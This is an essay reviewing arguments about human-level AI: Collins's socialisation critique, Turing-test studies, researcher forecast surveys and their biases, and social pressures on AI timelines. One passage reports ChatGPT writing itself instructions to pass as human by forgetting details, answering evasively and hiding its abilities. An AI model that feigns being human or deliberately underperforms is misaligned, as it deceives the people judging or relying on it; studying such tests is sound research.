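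In earlier imitation games between people, language had been the most reliable way to catch an impostor. Second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns, even though they had grown up in Finland. A model passed without having grown up in any society, which is a problem for the claim that people must take part in a society to sound like its members. The comparison isn't exact, because judges who suspect a person listen for small slips, whereas the model's judges were looking for stiff, bookish writing and the model had been instructed to write casually.

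Collins has changed his position. In the 2024 article he accepts that language models come closer to human socialisation than any earlier AI, and he no longer doubts their fluency. He now says they lack an upbringing. Small children hear a few trusted people call the same things by the same names, which Collins speculates is how they learn what truth is. A language model starts with the internet, where every opinion is available and nobody has sorted the reliable from the unreliable. Collins thinks a newborn baby that could miraculously read, and was given nothing but the internet, would never form a stable picture of the world either, even if it were conscious. AI companies try to repair this afterwards by having people rate the model's answers and training it on the ratings, which Collins calls "retrospective socialisation".

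As evidence, Collins reported that ChatGPT had listed six books by him, apparently only two of them correctly. A referee objected that a later version no longer made such mistakes. Collins replied that somebody might have patched that one fault by hand, and that if the company had found a deeper remedy, he would want to know how it worked. *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), which he wrote with three colleagues, extends the criticism to 13 kinds of failure. One is the tendency to answer even without a reliable basis, which Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) calls a "response imperative".

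It is becoming hard to say what evidence would count against this view. Collins and Thorne discuss a trick version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, but language models were solving it a year or so later. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to people having since discussed the trick online, or to engineers having fixed the answer by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They then invent a new version that models fail, and predict that models will soon pass it for the same reasons. They may well be right about Monty Hall, but they could explain away any success like this, while any failure would count as evidence that models can't reason.

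Unpublished problems would be a better test, and ARC-AGI-3 comes close because some of its games aren't public. Astra's score on it is therefore hard to attribute to written answers. But the score doesn't refute Collins, because he has long accepted that deep learning excels at games with fixed rules. His claim is about activities whose rules change with the society that practices them.

### Are the tests too easy?

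In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges after five minutes of questions, and newspapers reported that a machine had passed the Turing test. The persona excused clumsy English and limited knowledge, which made it harder for judges to tell that they were talking to a machine. Korb, who works on artificial intelligence, put "expert" in quotation marks when he described the professor behind the claim that the chatbot had passed.

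In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) call claims of a pass premature, arguing that none of the studies making them had followed Turing's instructions precisely. When they followed the instructions themselves, with GPT-4 as the machine, only one participant mistook it for a person. The disagreement with Jones and Bergen may be smaller than it seems, because a stricter test of GPT-4 doesn't show how the newer GPT-4.5 would do, and GPT-4o, which is related to GPT-4, also failed Jones and Bergen's test.

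Collins wants skilled judges who can ask about anything over a long period. Baum described this demand in 2020, before any of these models existed, so Collins didn't make the test harder in response to their results. The Finnish games come closer to meeting the demand than five-minute chats do, since they lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, though the typical judge asked only about five questions. The judges were also volunteers from a university's list of research participants, and Finns are a much broader group than gravitational-wave physicists. The obvious experiment is to put a language model in Collins's place and let the physicists question it about a current controversy. If it did as well as he did, it would have acquired interactional expertise without joining the group, and his second premise would no longer support his conclusion.

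### Do language models take part through their users?

Another reply to Collins is that a machine must take part in society, as he claims, but that language models already do, since millions of people talk to them every day. In *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue that the habits people form with language models spread into their dealings with one another.

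That shows that models influence society, but Collins's premise is about models learning from society. A television programme can change how a whole country talks without learning anything from its viewers. When Collins wrote in 2024, ChatGPT kept no memory of a conversation after it ended. The referee told him that newer models update themselves continually, and Collins reasonably asked how. If a company trains its next model on what users said to the last one, the new model does learn some things from society, but slowly and from private conversations rather than in a group whose members correct one another.

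*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares large models to print, markets and state bureaucracies, which let people use and reorganise information that other people have produced. On this view, the models are tools that a society uses rather than potential members of it. They may be very important without being anything like a person, and asking whether they are human-level could be a mistake. This view doesn't rule out their doing people's jobs, which is what most forecasts are about.

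The demand that machines take part in human society is also somewhat circular. In *Computer says*, a review of Collins's book, Timms (2018) says the core argument is that AI will never embed itself in human culture until it can use language as flexibly as humans do. According to Baum's review, a machine must instead be embedded in society before it can master the language. Children do both together and gradually, with patient adults. Collins suggests bringing up a machine in a family, as researchers once tried to do with the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky. The chimpanzees made little progress with language, but he thinks computers are more promising.

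### Human-like or human-level?

The prompt that ChatGPT wrote for itself in Finland was meant to help it pass for an ordinary person, not appear intelligent or helpful. The instructions were to forget details, answer evasively and avoid well-balanced arguments. The model had to hide some of its abilities to pass, so a machine could fail a Turing test by being too capable. The test measures whether a machine resembles people, while forecasters mostly ask whether it can do what people do.

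In a related objection, Baum questions whether language should rank first among cognitive skills. Collins values language because it gives people a culture, which other animals lack. Baum replies that a difference between people and animals needn't matter much for AI. He mentions researchers who put common sense or ethics first, but offers his own view only as an intuition.

Collins wouldn't necessarily disagree. He writes that he is concerned with reproducing human intelligence, and that machines have been better than people at some kinds of thinking since the slide rule. He expects computers to far outperform lawyers in bar examinations, and thinks they could surpass scientists in parts of molecular biology where everyone already agrees on the procedures. So he could be right about socialisation even if machines take over most paid work.

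His argument matters more for definitions that require a machine to do every task, including judging a strange new paper in a field where the experts settle such questions by talking to each other. Collins and Thorne say that language models "cannot or do not currently" have access to that talk, and the difference matters. If models lack only access, a research group could record its meetings and train a model on the transcripts, and deep learning might still reach human level from records. More recordings wouldn't help if the model would have to speak up in those meetings, be corrected and earn the others' trust.

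## When do researchers expect human-level AI, and how good have their forecasts been?

In four surveys, AI Impacts has asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do every occupation. The first three rows below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and the last from Portfolio.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
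|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

On the question about tasks, researchers' forecast for human-level AI fell from 45 years away to 18 over eight years. Most of the drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT's release. About 15% of invited researchers took part in 2023, and 10% in 2024.

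Researchers were already forecasting a date in the 2040s in 2012 and 2013, when Müller and Bostrom ran the survey reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040 to 2050, though the machine only had to do most professions as well as a typical person.

Forecasts from outside the research community tend to be earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put their central estimates in the 2030s. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five as of 2025, on both a weaker and a stronger definition. (Language models did most of the drafting of this review, and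 its human authors checked and revised it.)

In the newest survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, during the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, states that 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which leaves out physical work. With so few respondents, the share of all researchers who think AGI already exists could easily be anywhere from 14% to 30%, even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random.

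Cybernews also asked whether current methods are enough to reach AGI: 52% of respondents said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% that current methods suffice and 26% that they might. In the survey of 475 people mentioned earlier, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The two questions differ too much to show whether opinion has shifted. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is necessary may also think it is close. Of the 103 Cybernews respondents, 68 said that AGI exists or will within five years and 54 said that it needs a breakthrough, so at least 19 said both.

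### Forecasting a step on the way

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in the August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their timelines had become slightly shorter. They mainly forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, an earlier milestone than human-level AI. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

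Lifland and colleagues used to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive using measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of the longest coding tasks it can usually complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Lifland and colleagues now say this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will accelerate.

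They now prefer to start from uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. If uplift is *u* today, they estimate how long *u* − 1 takes to double and extend the trend to the uplift *u*\* that an Automated Coder would provide:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂((*u*\* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers work 1.5 times as fast today, that an Automated Coder would make them nine times as fast, and that *u* − 1 doubles every eight months. It has to grow from 0.5 to 8, which takes four doublings, or 32 months. If the engineers have overestimated their uplift and it is only 1.25, it takes one more doubling, or 40 months in total. If the uplift is 1.5 but the doubling time is 16 months, it takes 64 months. An error in today's uplift therefore changes the forecast much less than an error in its growth rate, which is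 harder to measure because it takes several reliable readings.

### How a survey arrives at one date

The headline dates of 2042 and 2047 from AI Impacts' surveys are calculated from averages, so they may not match any respondent's answer. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The surveyors fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If one researcher thinks there is a 90% chance by 2047 and another thinks there is a 10% chance, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2047, though neither thinks the chance is 50%.

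Averaging the years directly would be worse. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers from 2023. The median answer for when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was in 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people had entered enormous numbers.

Adamczewski also shows that researchers disagree widely, which a single forecast date obscures. Combining the questions about tasks and occupations, he finds that a quarter of researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100, one large group of answers is near zero and another is near certainty, so almost nobody's answer is close to the average.

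### Tasks and occupations

The dates for tasks and occupations should be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, or one can think of it as a single complicated task. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. The chance of automating every occupation by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of automating every task:

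P(every occupation by year *t*) ≥ P(every task by year *t*)

Researchers' answers break this rule by decades. In 2023 they predicted the occupations would be automated 69 years after the tasks, and in 2024 they predicted a gap of 56 years. The forecasts for tasks and occupations can't both be right. But individual respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves, because AI Impacts gave different versions of the question to random subsets of them.

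Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date for occupations to that question requiring economic deployment as well as ability. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". AI Impacts' own paper mentions two other differences, without claiming that they explain the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without a major disruption. And before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of such a job may well give a later date than they would if asked about "every task" in the abstract.

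Adamczewski finds that the task date has been reported far more widely than the occupation date. He prefers to combine the two questions, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, though he is only moderately confident that this is an improvement. The year 2073 falls between the two answers, and combining them doesn't show which is closer to the truth. But people who quote only 2047, the task date, leave out the occupation date that AI Impacts also found.

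### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the year in which a milestone will reach a given probability. It asks the other half for the probability that the milestone will be reached by a given year. These are the median answers from 2023, in Adamczewski's analysis:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance be 50%? | 20 | 70 |
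| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations)? | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, respondents asked for a year put the 50% point at 2043, while those asked for a probability reached 50% only in 2063. For occupations, those asked for a year put the 50% point at 2093, while those asked for a probability gave just 10% by 2073. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts averages the two versions, which is reasonable because neither is obviously neutral, but using only one could have shifted the headline date by a decade or more.

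The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel that regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Experts on the panel predicted what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had developed much as in a "rapid progress" scenario. Their average answer was 23%, which FRI first published as if it were the probability of rapid progress. FRI corrected its report after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. A predicted share of panelists is quite different from a probability. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, they would also be certain that most of the panel would not.

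### Who expects it sooner?

Company leaders expect the fastest progress. Sarma and colleagues report that some heads of frontier developers expect AGI within one to four years. The median expert on FRI's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Portfolio reports that the public expects less still, predicting slower progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. Experts thought generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%.

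For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could improve itself explosively, but the sample is too small to estimate the size of this difference across the field.

Company staff may have better evidence, since they use models that outsiders haven't seen. But people who think human-level AI is near also have more reason to apply for a job building it, so staff might expect it sooner even if they learned nothing on the job. If early access were the main cause of the disagreement, academics should move toward the staff's view within months of each release, when they can try the same model. A disagreement that lasted for years would need another explanation. The best test would be to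 ask researchers, both before and after they change jobs, when they expect human-level AI.

Company researchers and academics work together on the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, alongside Hinton, Bengio and other academics. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree sharply about timelines.

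In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. Different evidence is unlikely to explain this, since both groups publish at the same conferences and presumably read much the same papers. The difference doesn't show which group is mistaken.

Uneven response rates do affect the headline date. People with first degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to answer in 2023, and AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concludes that a perfectly representative sample would have given an earlier date. Portfolio reports that frontier developers' staff were probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, which would also make its date too late if they are as optimistic as Field and colleagues' interviews suggest. Women were about two-thirds as likely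 as average to answer, but they are only about a tenth of the researchers, so their lower response rate can't change the date much.

Grace acknowledges that people who work on AI safety are probably more eager to answer the survey. To limit this bias, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which roughly caps the share who were safety researchers. Grace is defending her own survey, but she calls its forecasts "rough estimates", and most of the biases she can measure make its forecasts for human-level AI later than those of the field as a whole.

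### Forecasts that were too early

Herbert Simon made his prediction about chess, which came true about 30 years late, in a speech in November 1957. In the same speech, he predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem by 1967, which didn't happen either. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Others made predictions like Simon's. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from 1950. The most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. Armstrong and Sotala used published predictions, though, and people willing to publish a date may not be typical.

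In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected date of human-level AI has moved earlier. Respondents forecast a wait of 45 years in 2016 but only 18 years in 2024. Had they kept to 45 years, the 2024 forecast would have been 2069 instead of 2042. An 18-year wait is well within the range that many earlier forecasters chose.

Forecasts for narrower tasks also became more cautious for a while. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers about 18 specific milestones, such as beating people at particular games. Respondents to its later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them. This suggests that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about most of these tasks, even though researchers now expect human-level AI sooner than the 2016 group did.

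### Forecasts that were too late

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with what happened over 18 months. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has an interest in the result, but he also scores his own forecasts and finds that they were too slow. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems.

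| What was forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
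| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they promised something in six months, it took six to 18 months.

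The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous and each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. Mathematicians haven't finished checking it, which could take years, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, according to Todd. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The survey forecast seems to have been decades too late, whereas Simon expected a computer to prove important new theorems about half a century before one did.

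The forecast of 2054 also seems inconsistent with the same survey's forecast of 2042 for every task, which suggests that many respondents had not compared the difficult items on the list with "every task" before giving a date. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could be better than every human mathematician and still fail at a problem that none of them has solved.

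The junior professionals whom Epoch AI studied made mostly accurate forecasts, so not everyone has underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd's measures also mostly track the front-runners in AI, where any surprise is likely to be faster progress than expected. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP and employment, where AI's effects depend on adoption by ordinary businesses.

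Todd traces his forecasting errors to two causes. Progress sped up in 2024, and he assumed that it would fall halfway back to the old rate. He also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects a score of 10% to rise only to 12% has assumed a sharp slowdown without noticing. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

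### From next year's benchmarks to human-level AI

If forecasters keep being surprised by fast progress, they should expect human-level AI sooner, but how much sooner depends on how likely the surprise would have been even if human-level AI were further off. In an invented example, a forecaster gives human-level AI by 2035 a 30% chance. She thinks benchmark scores have a 90% chance of beating forecasts if it is coming by then, and a 60% chance if it isn't. If they do beat forecasts, her estimate rises to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or 39%. If she thought the scores were equally likely to beat forecasts in both cases, it would stay at 30%. Unless she is sure that benchmark progress would be slow if human-level AI were coming later, one year of fast progress can't make her confident that it will arrive by 2035.

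The definition of human-level AI used in the surveys makes the connection looser still. If machines have to do every task, the date is set by whichever task takes longest:

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

AI could reach the milestones in mathematics and programming decades early without changing *T* if the last task it mastered was something like installing the wiring in a house, which is on AI Impacts' list. Early success in mathematics is evidence about *T* only if whatever caused it will also speed up progress on the slowest task. Under a definition limited to intellectual work, like Cybernews's, early success in mathematics is stronger evidence.

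Automating programming and research could speed up progress on every other task. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. If it is, an early Automated Coder would bring forward even the tasks that would otherwise take AI longest to learn. Today's benchmark scores don't test the argument, because it concerns what happens after AI has taken over most research.

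Recent surprises seem to change researchers' forecasts for distant milestones far more than for near ones. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecasts moved one year earlier on average for 32 specific tasks and 13 years earlier for human-level AI. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because someone who expects everything to take a fifth less time will move a milestone five years away by one year and one 38 years away by nearly eight. The remaining five or so years would need another explanation, such as a belief that progress will keep accelerating.

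Progress can also be uneven. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that language models abruptly improved at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. A forecaster who extends a smooth trend could therefore predict one ability too late and another too early, even if her forecasts are right on average.

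The company leaders' better record over 18 months doesn't transfer easily to their dates for AGI. Multiplying their forecasts by Todd's factor of one to three turns "within four years" into four to 12 years. The factor also comes from promises about the next version of a product, which the leaders have a good deal of control over.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, complains that promises about AGI lie too far in the future to check now. One part of the 2023 survey can soon be checked, because its combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027. If that doesn't happen, it will be only weak evidence against the forecast, since an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten.

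## Which social pressures bias the forecasts, and in which direction?

A social pressure biases a forecast if it changes the predicted date while the evidence stays the same. People who forecast human-level AI face some pressures towards early dates and others towards late ones, and a few have reasons to keep their dates private. Showing that these pressures exist is much easier than measuring them.

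### Money, recruits and attention

An AI company that wants investors has a reason to predict that human-level AI will arrive soon. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) uses Rayner's term "novelty trap" for a wider version of the problem. Funders have plenty of money but want quick returns, so researchers gain by exaggerating how fast and inventive their work is and by playing down doubts about its safety. Thais mentions the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on the ImageNet benchmark to advertise a better score. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2035 the way outsiders can check a claim like Baidu's about what a system can already do.

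Fear of a rival can raise money too. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million trying to build intelligent computers out of many processors working in parallel. In response, American companies formed a research consortium, and the US Defense Department began a large programme whose aims included self-driving tanks. The Japanese project fell well short of its goals. In 1992 The New York Times reported that some American computer scientists were saying privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the Japanese threat to get more money from Washington. This is fairly direct evidence that researchers have exaggerated the pace of AI to get funding, though the remarks were anonymous.

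Recruitment can leave a company with staff who expect human-level AI sooner than the field as a whole does, even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect it within ten years. Half of them join frontier developers because they want to be there when it happens, and so do a tenth of the other 800. The companies then employ 180 researchers, of whom 56% expect human-level AI within ten years, compared with 12% of those outside and 20% of the whole field. A journalist who asks only the staff will therefore hear earlier dates than the field as a whole expects, and a surveyor who can't reach the staff will hear later ones.

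Early dates also attract attention. The AI Futures Project said that almost a million people visited the website for its scenario *AI 2027* within a few weeks. Journalists can be just as interested when a famous date moves later. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several news articles contained substantial errors, including one in The Guardian headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". A forecaster who moved from 2080 to 2085 would probably not receive such coverage.

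### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, made the best-known case that these pressures distort forecasts. In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, she argued that optimistic founders get more money than cautious ones, and gave the Human Brain Project as an example. Its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. It had not done so by 2019, though by Taylor's account it got 1.3 billion euros from the European Union.

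Taylor was also suspicious of secrecy. She described an AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but withheld many of its reasons because they might help somebody build it sooner. A colleague called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. She also thought hostility towards critics such as Dreyfus and Marcus protected forecasts of early AGI. If critics have to offer an alternative route to AGI before anyone will listen, every accepted criticism comes with a new reason to expect AGI.

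Despite the title, Taylor blamed motivated reasoning and didn't think that most of the people involved were consciously lying. She also said she wasn't certain that AGI would take more than 20 years.

One reader objected that "scam" was the wrong word for honest people with unconscious biases. Taylor replied that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not its founder knows he is lying. The same reader said that most of the people he knew who expected imminent AGI worked for non-profits, so business motives didn't explain their views. Someone else pointed out that non-profits and universities sell advice, and that a technology with great opportunities and great risks helps them sell it.

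A more damaging objection was that early dates were not the field's dominant view in 2019. LeCun, who had told Marcus to stop making a career of criticism, was telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far away, so he can hardly have been protecting early dates. According to a December 2018 news headline, Hinton and Hassabis thought AGI was "nowhere close to being a reality". Hassabis was running DeepMind, an expensive laboratory whose goal was AGI, and had about as strong a financial motive as anyone to promise it soon. He now thinks AGI is possible within five years, and his motives can't easily explain the change because he had them all along.

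Some of the disagreement was about how much experience a human-level AI would need in training, not about social pressure. A draft calculation that Taylor defended gave a 99% chance that the number of lifetimes of experience needed would be more than 10,000 times the number of games AlphaZero needed to learn Go. One of her critics put the chance nearer 50%. People who accept Taylor's figure need to explain why so many others expect AGI soon, and social pressure is a natural explanation, but there is much less to explain if the critic's figure is right.

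Taylor ended by citing a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, by 2029, which she considered a major deception. Since then, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, and one reader who returned to the essay six years later wrote that he had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. This record counts against Taylor's doubts about the technology, but it doesn't refute her claim about incentives. If a founder would have promised AGI by 2029 whatever the evidence, the promise gave investors no information, even if it comes true.

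### A field that remembers being right

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree that hype is rewarded but think this explains only part of the problem. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay from around 2022, they argue that many deep learning researchers sincerely believe their predictions, and they look for the causes in the field's culture.

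The main social pressure is a belief that all learning problems are alike, so that anyone with enough examples can solve a new one with the methods that worked before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that recognising a face is very different from predicting whether somebody will commit a crime, because the facts that decide whether they will may not be in any dataset. A researcher who overlooks this difference will take success at recognising faces as a sign that crime can be predicted too.

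Neural network researchers heard for decades that their method couldn't do one thing or another, and then it did. So when somebody tells them that it can't predict job performance, they tend to assume that the critic is another uninformed outsider who will soon be proved wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that researchers undervalue people who know a profession from the inside, and so misjudge how much of a doctor's or social worker's job a machine could do. Finally, machine learning made its money in advertising and online recommendations, where mistakes do little harm. Researchers got used to calling a problem solved when the benchmark score was good, while engineers who build cars expect the last 10% to be most of the work.

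Narayanan and Kapoor concede that each of these beliefs has some truth in it. Their evidence comes mostly from their own conversations with researchers, and they don't measure anyone's overconfidence. They first wrote that researchers were surprised to hear that AI struggles to predict the future, but later corrected this to say that researchers were surprised by how low the accuracy is and how rarely deep learning beats simple statistical methods. A reader who otherwise liked the essay objected to their description of language processing as a "highly circumscribed" domain like chess, saying that it only looks that way to people who don't know the subject.

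Narayanan and Kapoor's warnings have had mixed success. They said everyone was still waiting for driverless taxis, which now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though years later than companists had promised. They also declined to "waste your time" arguing with people who thought that existing methods and more hardware would lead to AGI. Scaling has since taken language models much further than most researchers in that field expected, although it is still unclear whether scaling is enough. But they were right to separate benchmark scores from effects on the world, since AI has beaten most forecasts on benchmarks without yet having a large effect on GDP. Their point about social prediction doesn't depend on how their other warnings fared, because a model's ability to prove theorems gives little reason to think that anyone can predict crimes.

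Critics of hype can also extrapolate too far. A critic who has watched companies miss their target dates for ten years has as much reason to expect another miss as a deep learning researcher has to expect another success. Thais wrote in 2024 that only a handful of prototype self-driving vehicles had been tested on public roads, when Waymo was already selling rides in driverless cars.

### Reasons to give a late date, or none

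AI researchers who remember the AI winters have two reasons to forecast late dates for human-level AI. They learned that intelligence was harder to build than it looked, which is evidence for a late date. They also learned that funders punish broken promises, which biases their forecasts toward later dates because a late date is safer for their careers whether or not it is correct. Researchers may find it hard to tell which reason is influencing their own forecasts, and outsiders usually can't.

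According to one reply to Taylor's essay, it is especially comfortable for a researcher to believe that AGI is unrealistic or very distant but that practical applications of AI will be profound. A researcher with this view can still ask for grants and doesn't have to think about what AGI would do to the world. Another reply said that many AI researchers at the time saw late dates for AGI as more scientifically respectable, while early dates had a reputation for hype.

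The best-known forecast of the early 2020s erred on the late side. In her *Biological Anchors* report, Ajeya Cotra estimated when researchers could afford enough computing power to train a human-level AI, and her central dates were in the 2050s. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that "no longer seems plausible", and most of the discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Most of those who challenged her assumptions at the time have fared worse. One badly estimated number can move the result of such a calculation by many years, so her error is not evidence that she chose a date her colleagues would find respectable.

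Other people don't say why they expect AGI soon, because their reasons might help somebody build it. For example, if a researcher thinks two existing techniques would work well together, saying so might lead somebody to combine them. Taylor's critics compared such researchers to physicists who kept quiet about nuclear weapons. If many researchers did this, the published arguments would make AGI seem further away than the researchers themselves believe. Outsiders can't tell them from people who have no good reasons, as Taylor complained. As a compromise, one reader suggested that forecasters publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning they are holding back.

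### Playing down the danger

Companies may also have a commercial interest in encouraging doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Baum considered this in a 2018 paper, *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*. He calls scepticism politicised if people express it in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. His model is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that scientists hadn't settled whether smoking causes cancer, to delay regulation of cigarettes. Fossil fuel companies later did much the same with global warming.

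Baum describes politicised doubt about superintelligence as a possibility, and he found none politicised to the extent of the tobacco case. No sceptics were running advertising campaigns, and most of the debate looked like ordinary scholarship. He saw only hints of politicisation, such as academics who might be protecting their field's reputation and reassuring remarks by Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company. He admits that the motive attributed to Zuckerberg may be conjecture. Of 45 AGI projects in a survey he cites, only two dismissed concerns about the technology's risks.

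He did think such a campaign would work unusually well. The people who understand AI best are often the people building it, as if tobacco agronomists were the main experts on cancer. Some AI companies also run the websites where the public gets its information. And superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody can settle the question with an experiment.

Some companies have reassured politicians about AI. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) cites a 2017 news article headlined "IBM is telling Congress not to fear the rise of an AI 'overlord'". A company may say this because it is true, and one article isn't evidence of a campaign like the tobacco industry's.

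The comparison with climate change denial can also go too far. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes sceptics as doubting the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". But people generally join that community because they already worry about AI, so its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists, few of whom chose their field because they were already convinced of the answer.

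Critics of the AI industry make the opposite accusation. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", and that governments now put their energy into speculative future systems. Baum had already written that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, just as polluters advertise their love of nature. If reassurance and alarm can both serve a company's interests, neither reveals much about its motives.

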